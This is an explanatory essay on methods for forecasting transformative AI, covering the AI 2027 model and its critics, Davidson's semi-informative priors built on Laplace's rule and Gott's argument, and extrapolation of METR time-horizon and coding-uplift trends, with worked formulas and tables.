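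Transformative AI has not arrived, so a forecasting method can be tested as a whole only on other technologies. Someone who forecasts transformative AI from the money and time spent on AI could check what the same method would have predicted for powered flight in 1890.

### Plausible changes in the inputs

Recomputing a forecast date with other defensible inputs shows how much the date depends on each input. The first version of the *AI 2027* model used the same 10% figure in every run with accelerating growth, although titotal found that it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland's next version let it vary. When Grilo ran the group's December 2025 model without accelerating growth, the model predicted that the automated coder would not arrive until 2042.

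Other detailed models have this weakness too. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates how AI could speed up its own development. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting an error in some of the model's key inputs appears to move its median forecast for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

An argument that fails this test may still be useful if the forecaster widens its range. Passing too easily is also a bad sign, because a date that stays the same whatever the inputs would also stay the same when the evidence changes.

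### Information already counted

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and then finds two arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the arguments are independent, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. If both rest on the same measurements, the second adds nothing and the probability should be 43%.

It can be hard to see when opinions or arguments share a source. Sempere would like to know what people who work on the most advanced AI systems conclude from that experience alone, but they may already have absorbed the AI safety community's views, and to that extent their opinions aren't a separate source. Similarly, Karnofsky discloses that three of his angles on the burden of proof rest on analyses by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped run at the time.

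Overlap can also occur within a single model. In its second method, *AI 2027* assumed that the doubling time would have fallen to about three months by the time AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench. It chose this figure partly because doublings might speed up along the way, but also used it in the runs that were supposed to exclude any speedup.

A commenter called JWS objected more broadly, under titotal's post, that the *AI 2027* model formalizes what its makers believed, so it gives people who rejected those beliefs no reason to accept them. The model is still useful for showing what date the beliefs imply, but that date isn't further evidence that the beliefs are right.

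### Choosing an argument after seeing its answer

An argument can pass all six tests and still mislead if somebody picked it for its conclusion. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of giving a date before 2035 if transformative AI will arrive by then, and a 10% chance if it won't. An early date then has a likelihood ratio of 8. But suppose the forecaster tries 15 independent variants of the method and reports one that gives an early date. At least one variant will do so 79% of the time if AI won't arrive by 2035, and almost always if it will, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3.

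titotal demonstrated how much room there is for such choices. He drew six curves that all arguably fitted the time-horizon data, provided that one accepted a plausible excuse for ignoring certain points. In June 2025 they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away to never. He endorsed none of them.

Communities also select arguments. Sempere wrote in 2023 about existential risk from AI, but his reasoning applies equally to timelines. A small, capable group had spent years developing arguments that AI would be dangerous, and no comparable group had spent as long arguing the opposite. A member of his forecasting team compared this to Christian apologetics. People who find the case absurd work on something else, so the best counterarguments may never get written. Even for someone who has read everything, a count of the surviving arguments partly reflects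 who kept working on the question. This doesn't show that the group's view is false, since defenders of evolution also outnumber and outargue their opponents.

Critics are also selective in which errors they look for. Mowshowitz notes that titotal's blog is largely devoted to debunking claims about AI. A critic looking for reasons to expect later dates will tend to find the errors that made a forecast too early.

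Forecasters can guard against bias by fixing their method before they see the result. Lifland tried this when he estimated how much easier each doubling becomes, without knowing what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied about 7% per doubling, and his comparison of weeks with years about 30%. The group settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past poorly and seemed too aggressive next to other trends. The group therefore chose its final figure after seeing the results, but readers can see where it used judgment.

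### Is a flawed model better than none?

Few arguments about transformative AI will pass every test, so forecasters have to decide what to do with those that fail some. titotal took a strict view, writing that a model should have strong conceptual justification or empirical validation before people base decisions on it. He thought *AI 2027*'s model had neither. He declined to offer a replacement because he expected his own to be shaky too, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

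Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. Ben West, another commenter, asked whether any model met titotal's standard and, if none did, how people were supposed to decide anything. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* likewise objects that titotal applied the standards of physics to decisions that nobody can postpone.

In its longer reply, the AI Futures Project argues that the alternative to modeling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over a career. Someone who enrolls without estimating when AGI will arrive is in effect betting that it is far off. "Extreme uncertainty" isn't a neutral starting point either. Spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next 1,000 years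 gives it a 1% chance in the next decade, but giving some weight to what AI company executives expect makes that chance much higher.

JWS argued that a bad model is not always better than no model and gave two cautionary cases. The first was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that Soviet output would overtake that of the United States, which it never did. Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to the growth rates they assume. An economy half the size of another catches up in about 35 years if it grows two percentage points faster, in about 70 years if it grows one point faster, and never if it grows at the same rate.

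The second case is "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. JWS recalls that politicians used it to justify austerity across Europe in the 2010s. Because of a spreadsheet error, an average that should have covered about 20 countries included only 15. Testing whether the answer responded to the evidence would have exposed the error, because changing the figures for any omitted country would not have changed the average.

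These cases show that a formal model can lend authority to a mistake. JWS chose them because they went wrong, so they can't show how often models do this. They also don't show what people would have believed or done without the models. Economists might have overestimated the Soviet Union anyway, and governments might have cut spending for other reasons.

The two sides also meant different things by "having no model." Lifland was comparing his model with unaided intuition about the same question. JWS was thinking of ways to decide that don't require a probability for each year, such as common-sense rules or the best available explanation of events.

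Gregory Lewis, another commenter, pointed to a compromise. He read titotal's position as implying that anyone who relies on models should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, and should give *AI 2027*'s very little weight. How to set such weights is a separate problem, but a flawed model does harm when it gets too much weight. Suppose the prior is 20% and the model warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Someone who uses it correctly moves to 23%. Someone who is impressed by the graphs and treats the ratio as 5 moves to 56%, which is a larger error than ignoring the model and staying at 20%.

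How much a flaw matters also depends on the decision. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A student who would skip law school only if that chance were above 40% should have changed her mind, but 30% is probably still enough to justify some preparation by a government.

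## Arguments from how long AI research has gone on

Karnofsky took his base rate, a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). That figure comes from a weighted mixture of several rules, which also gives 8% by 2036. Each rule starts from the same thought experiment. Someone went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Once a year she learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet, and from this she must estimate how likely AGI is by 2036. Davidson uses the usual definition of AGI but adds that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

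### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest answer uses only the number of years without success. It comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. This avoids simply using the share of past successes, which would give a probability of 100% after only three days.

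For AGI, each year of research is a trial. If the chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The probability that n years fail and the next one succeeds is the average of p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing this by the probability that the first n years fail, 1/(n + 1), gives the chance of success next year after n failures, 1/(n + 2). Dividing the number of successes by the number of trials gives the same answer if we add two *virtual* trials, one success and one failure, before the first real one.

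By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Where Laplace's rule goes wrong

Under this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. These high starting probabilities also inflate the forecast for 2036, because only the record of failure since 1956 lowers that forecast.

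The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five of them and the chance of AGI in that decade is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If a trial lasts a month, there are 120 and the chance is 99%.

However, the length of a trial barely affects the forecast for 2036. Two-year trials give 19.5% and monthly trials give 20.0%. After so many failures, the two virtual trials have little effect, and the forecast depends mainly on the ratio of future trials to past ones. Both faults therefore arise because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short it is.

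### The time-invariant rule and Gott's argument

One way to get rid of the unit is to make the trials ever shorter. Suppose research has lasted T years, the forecast looks t years ahead, and each trial lasts d years. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of t/(T + t + d). As d shrinks to zero, this becomes

chance of success within t years = t/(T + t)

This time-invariant version gives the same forecast whether time is measured in months or years. As of the end of 2020, its forecast for 2036 is 16/80, or 20%.

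The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 without using trials. He assumed that an observer sees a thing at a random point in its total duration. The observer then has a 50% chance of being in the second half, when less time remains than has already passed. More generally, a thing that has lasted T years will end within t more years if the elapsed fraction of its duration is greater than T/(T + t), which has a probability of t/(T + t). After 70 years of AI research, Gott's argument gives a 50% chance that the search for AGI will last between 23 and 210 more years.

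A forecaster can't count the two arguments as separate evidence, since they apply the same formula to the same number. But they have different premises, and Gott's premise that we are observing at a random moment is doubtful here, because far more people ask about AGI now than in 1960. Suppose instead that the observer is a random AI researcher, and that the number of researchers grows by 11% a year until AGI arrives. Half of all the research then takes place in the last 6.6 years, so the median estimate is that AGI is about seven years away. Sampling a random moment gives a median of 70 years, and no fact about AI determines which way of sampling is right.

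Davidson distrusts any argument of the form "this has gone on for Y years, so it will probably go on for about Y more". People don't expect a month-old building to come down next month, because most buildings stand for much longer than that. Elapsed time is a good guide only when something has already lasted much longer than people had reason to expect. The time-invariant rule doesn't account for such reasons, so after one year of AI research it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the second year.

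### Four adjustable inputs

Davidson keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes.

The *first-trial probability*, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets N at 2, while Davidson prefers about 300. He chooses N to match a judgment about a whole period, such as the chance of success within a century. If he counted trials in months instead of years, N would rise in proportion and the forecast would stay the same.

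The number of *virtual successes*, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds on to that starting probability. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Suppose the starting chance is 1/100. A hundred failures lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/1100 with a tenth of one, and to only 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/1100 is too steep and the drop to 1/110 too small for someone who is unsure how hard AGI is, so he uses between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

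The other two inputs are the start date, from which failures begin to count, and the definition of a trial.

With one virtual success, the chance of failing in each of the next m trials is a product that cancels as before, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success in the next m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%, by 2036. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 16/81 again. Before any failures (n = 0), the chance reaches one half when m = N − 1, so N = 300 implies a median wait of 299 years from 1956.

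In this formula, 100 extra failures have the same effect as adding 100 to N, so an earlier start date lowers the forecast. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally would give only 0.2% by 2036, but a year in the Roman Empire would then count as much as 1990. Davidson therefore weights years by technological progress, measured by growth in French income per person. All the years before 1956 then count as 139 modern ones, and the forecast is 16/518, or 3.1%. Starting in 2000, when a computer about as powerful as the brain first cost around $1 billion, gives 4.8%. If N is 300, neither choice changes the forecast much.

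### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters much more, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. He considers all four weak evidence.

He gives the most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field has explicitly tried to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that would make N about 76. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and AGI may be unusually ambitious. His cautious estimate is a 25% chance in the first 100 years, or N = 300 (100/399 is about 25%). An optimist might expect a 50% chance within 50 years, or N = 50. He thinks a chance below 3% in the first 100 years, or N = 3000, would be hard to defend.

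Davidson derives upper limits from two other classes. For the first, he supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a high chance of success every year, we would expect several successes per decade. He expects fewer than 0.5 on average, so he sets a limit of 1/100. The second class contains developments that transformed work and society. He assumes there have been two in history and, allowing for faster recent progress, arrives at a limit of 1/130.

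The last class, notable unsolved mathematical conjectures, has the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that such a conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. But Davidson considers this class the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

| First-trial probability | Median wait from 1956 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
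|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The first column (the first-trial probability) is easy to confuse with the third (the chance of AGI by 2036). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the method, mistakenly gives 4%, the chance by 2036, as the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 4% would put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

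Davidson's reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply, and the time between the first idea for a technology and its realization. Davidson did not work out what these would imply. Estimates from the last one depend heavily on what counts as the first idea and as its realization. The computer took about a century if one counts from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight took more than two thousand years if one counts from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers.

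The history of AI can rule out some values of N. The chance of 64 failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N + 63), which is 1.5% under Laplace's rule and 82% with N = 300, so the failures favor N = 300 by a likelihood ratio of 54. They barely help to choose between values within Davidson's range. The chance is 61% with N = 100 and 94% with N = 1000, a ratio of only 1.5. The choice between those two values changes the forecast sixfold, and it depends almost entirely on judgments about reference classes.

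Davidson also knew that AGI had not arrived when he made those judgments. One of his reasons for staying below 1/100 is that higher values, combined with the failures so far, would strongly suggest that AGI is impossible. To that extent he counts the failures twice. At N = 300 the double counting matters little, because 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

### Why the forecast fell as AI improved

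If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. Laplace's rule would give a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI by then, and N = 300 would give 10/379, or 2.6%. Both forecasts would be more than a third lower than at the end of 2020.

AI improved greatly over the same period. The largest training run as of 2020 produced GPT-3, a language model that cost about $4.6 million to train. By April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

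The forecast fell mainly because less time is left. When the end date is fixed, past and future trials always add up to the same number (80 for 2036), so with N = 300 the chance of AGI by that date is the number of remaining years divided by 379. Each year without AGI lowers this chance by 0.26 percentage points, regardless of AI progress that year. The chance of AGI within the *next ten years* hardly changes, from 2.68% at the end of 2020 to 2.64% at the end of 2026.

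So the lower figure is not evidence that AGI has become less likely, because the woman in isolation has heard "not yet" six more times but doesn't know what the new systems can do. A forecaster who knows what they can do has to add that evidence separately.

The calculation also undermines a common argument for late dates, that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed to build it for 70 years. With N = 300, those failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who uses this method and gets 1% by 2036 must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries. The failures do more to limit high forecasts. N can't be less than 1, so for someone who counts calendar years from 1956, the formula gives at most 10/80, or 12.5%, by 2036.

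### Counting researchers or computation

A year of AI research involved far more people in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He justifies it with a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. If φ is less than 1, the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is all the research done so far. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage (about 2% if φ is 0.5). So if equal percentage gains in technology are equally likely to produce AGI, equal percentage gains in research are too.

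This version raises the forecast because AI research has grown unusually fast. The US research workforce grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before 2019. A year of 11% growth counts as about 2.5 times as many trials as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as 160 ordinary years of research, and the next 16 as 40. With N = 300, the chance by 2036 is 40/499, or 8%. From the end of 2026 it is 25/499, or 5%, if growth continues at the same rate. Multiplying the trials by 2.5 only doubles the first forecast because it also multiplies the past failures.

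If every researcher-year were a trial, Laplace's rule would give a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects that definition because, with a growing workforce, it concentrates most of the probability into about 20 years. Even after a thousand years of failure, a forecaster using it would be just as confident as before that AGI would arrive in the following year.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This version requires an estimate of how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition benchmark by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings, in seven years. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson treats five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research.

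At ordinary growth rates research doubles every 16.5 years, so a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 ordinary years. Computation grew by almost 18 factors of ten between one dollar's worth in 1956 and GPT-3, which counts as 193 ordinary years. Davidson expected between 3.3 and 6.3 more tenfold increases by 2036, depending on whether the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion. Those increases add 36 to 69 ordinary years, each treated as one trial, and give a chance of 7% to 12%. His central figure for this version is higher, at 15%, mostly because he gives half the weight to a much later start date, which leaves few failed trials to count.

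The central forecast for 2036 therefore rises from 4% to 8% to 15% as the definition of a trial changes. Epoch AI considers these adjustments and the choice of reference classes the most important parts of the method. The versions based on researchers and computation respond to new evidence only if it is about effort. If companies spent ten times as much on training and their systems got no better, the computation version would add as many trials as if the systems had improved. A forecaster who uses this version has already counted the growth of computation.

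### Objections to treating research as trials

The method assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%. Requiring two achievements instead of one raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because it moved probability from the earliest years to later ones. He also discusses the objection in a reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

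This reply works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Someone who knows that three independent problems remain, and applies Laplace's rule to each, gets a 0.8% chance (0.2³) that all three will be solved by 2036. That may be much too low, since independence is a strong assumption. Under this model, even if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, that would not raise the estimated chance of solving the last three.

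Another worry is that the method would give a sizable probability to almost anything, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different for the stone, because no scientific field is looking for it, people searched for centuries without success, and it is probably impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. This reply is less effective for mind reading or a cure for aging, which scientists do work on. But ten technologies with a 4.2% chance each over 16 years would produce only 0.42 successes on average, which isn't absurd.

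AGI might also be impossible for some unknown reason. Suppose a forecaster gave that a 20% chance in 1956 and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. After 64 failures, she should be 94% sure that AGI is impossible, and her chance of AGI by 2036 is only about 1%. With N = 100 instead, the probability that it is impossible rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Laplace's rule was more optimistic in 1956 but gives the lower forecast, because under it the 64 failures are much stronger evidence that AGI is impossible. The optimism of AI's founders is weak support for a high starting probability, since the founders of many failed projects were presumably optimistic too.

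### Using the result as a prior

The method deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how much computation AGI might need and what experts expect. Its result is therefore a poor final forecast but a suitable prior. In 2021, Davidson informally took some of the missing evidence into account. He thought the gap between AI and human abilities was a reason to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, and that expert surveys were a reason to raise it for the coming decades.

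The prior cannot distinguish between similar milestones. Davidson admits that his judgments about reference classes would probably stay the same if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet.

The method also has not been tested on other technologies. Davidson suggested listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century and checking whether the method would have given them well-calibrated probabilities, but he left this to future research. Until someone does this, the range from 1/1000 to 1/100 is an informed guess.

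The strength of the other evidence a forecaster needs depends on where in that range she starts. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who starts from N = 300 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. She needs 17 with N = 100 and 107 with N = 1000. If she counts researcher-years, with N = 300, she needs 19. These differences matter most when the evidence is moderate. A ratio of 20 gives a 54% chance with N = 100 and 16% with N = 1000, while a ratio of 1,000 gives at least 90% with either.

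## Arguments that extend a measured trend

A forecaster who starts from Davidson's prior still needs evidence about what AI systems can do, and many forecasters get it from a trend. They pick a measure of AI that has grown steadily, assume it will keep growing at the same rate, and calculate when it will reach the level that marks the milestone.

Each step is a premise. The measure has to track what matters for the milestone, its growth has to continue, and somebody has to know which level marks the milestone. If all three hold and the measure doubles at regular intervals, then

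waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by today's level, so a target eight times today's level is three doublings away. A forecaster who sets the target twice as high as it should be predicts a date one doubling time too late. If she overestimates the doubling time by a factor of two, her predicted wait is twice as long as it should be.

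### How METR measures time horizons

Trends in most benchmark scores are hard to extend because AI systems soon get nearly every question right, and scores on the harder test that follows aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) credits METR with a solution, which is to rank tasks by how long they take a skilled person. This puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale.

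METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

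Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and the gap is larger when the curve is shallower. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

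A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster, so it isn't working alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

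The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR's professionals start without the project knowledge that people in real jobs rely on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

If the human times are too long by the same factor for every task, the trend's slope stays the same and the forecast date moves by a fixed number of doubling times. An error that grows with the length of the task is worse, because it makes the doubling time wrong too. METR's data could contain this kind of error. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January, the test suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

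### From 16 hours to a working year

In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. If the milestone is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, reaching it from 16 hours takes about seven doublings (log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7.0).

METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days for data since 2024, 131 days for data since 2023 and 196 days for data since 2019. The table shows the wait in years from March 2026. Its 80% rows rest on the assumption that the ratio between the two horizons is the same for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, about ten to one.

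| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 20,000 hours, 50% success | 10.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 10.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 20,000 hours, 80% success | 13.7 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

The earliest date in the table is late 2027 and the latest is in mid-2033, although every row uses the same measurements.

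The starting level is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite because it has too few tasks that the best models fail, so the 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every wait in the table is one doubling time too long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, which take 11 months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

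### Which choice moves the date most

In the first row of the table, the choice of data window moves the date by two years. Making the target ten times longer adds 0.8 to 1.8 years, and so does requiring 80% success. At the middle doubling time, the target would have to change about fiftyfold to move the date by two years.

Forecasters disagree by that much about the target. The thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for *AI 2027*, 1.5 months and ten years of work, differ by a factor of 80. So the window matters most to the few people who can claim to know the target within a factor of about ten.

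Part of the difference between the doubling times comes from the test suite. When METR replaced its old suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two suites shared many tasks and most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 95% interval for the new doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the working-year target between 2.0 and 3.1 years away.

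In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its estimates, but the long-run trend hardly changed. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file, later put the doubling time at about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

The case for the 89-day rate is that progress sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. AI companies had been using little computation for it and could increase that amount quickly. The post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the companies' computation, presumably because it can then grow no faster than the total. A forecaster who accepts this might use 89 days for one year and 196 days afterward. The first four doublings would then take a year and the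 other three another year and a half, for a total of 2.5 years, the same as at 131 days.

The choice of tasks may matter as much as any of this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. The post's author had expected a factor of about four. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The horizons on these two kinds of task differ by more than five doublings, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. An automated coder has to do the internal tasks, which suggests dates one or two doublings later than those in the table.

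The mismatch is larger for AGI. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude equals about 3.3 doublings. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's trend provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

### METR's results from November 2026

METR published an update based on public models on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) relays figures from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. By that account, METR added much longer tasks to its suite, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the time horizon doubles roughly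 every 3.6 months.

If a work week is 40 hours, a working year is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take until May 2028, 20 months after OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. Starting from 16 hours in March at the same rate gives April 2028. The two dates agree partly by luck, since METR changed its tasks in between and the 16 hours were a lower bound. But the new result supports the shorter doubling times rather than the 196-day one.

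It is weaker evidence for the premise that the measure tracks what matters. Faisal also reports that the models still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment. If choosing what to work on is the last part of research that AI systems learn, the horizon on well-specified tasks could exceed a working year well before a company is ready to do without its programmers.

### Curves that reach infinity

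Assuming a constant doubling time means choosing an exponential curve. METR compared several curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

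In many runs of the forecast behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the next takes 0.9D and the one after that 0.81D. The first n doublings together take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = D(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total time approaches D/0.1, or ten times the first doubling time. The model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting level.

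This is why the most likely date hardly depended on the Reddit user's change from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes 36 doublings, which fill the first 44 of the 45 months. The horizon then has to rise from 15 minutes to infinity in the remaining month. A start at 15 minutes reaches a 2,000-hour horizon after 34 months, and a start at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, gets there only 11 months later, after just under 45 months.

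The AI Futures Project replies to the nanosecond example that a forecaster who starts from weaker AI should also assume a longer first doubling. That answers the example, but the date still depends on the length of the first doubling and on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend reaches infinity after 64 months with Lifland's estimate of a 7% reduction per doubling, and after 15 months with Lifland's other estimate, 30%. The group's later median of 8% gives 56 months.

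There is a serious argument that each doubling should be easier than the last. Someone who can carry out a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, whereas someone who can only work for a minute unsupervised may lack many of the skills for an hour's work. If AI systems eventually learn every skill that long projects require, no project would be too long for them. titotal objects to how quickly the model reaches that point. With its median settings, the horizon rises from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, a period in which computing power, data and staff barely change. The model also accounts separately for AI speeding up AI research, so titotal suspects that it counts the same acceleration twice.

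Doubling times that get shorter as the measurement window moves later could come from an accelerating curve or from a single change to a faster constant rate in 2024, and recent data can't easily settle which. The difference is modest for near targets and larger for distant ones. Starting from a 16-hour horizon and an 89-day doubling time, a working-year horizon arrives in 1.7 years at a constant rate, or 1.3 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A 20,000-hour horizon arrives in 1.6 years instead of 2.5 under the same 10% reduction, and every target, however large, arrives within 2.4 years.

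For a while, new measurements were also a poor test of the *AI 2027* model, because the AI Futures Project had circulated a graph of a simplified curve that the full model did not produce. titotal criticized people for plotting new AI systems on it as if it were the forecast, and Lifland apologized for the graph. By August 2026, the group considered the shape of the horizon trend one of the method's main weaknesses, since reasonable people disagree about the shape and get vastly different dates as a result.

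### Coding uplift

The group's preferred alternative is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that can grow exponentially is uplift minus 1. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂(19 / 1), or 4.2 doublings, and takes 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time.

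| Change | Doublings | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
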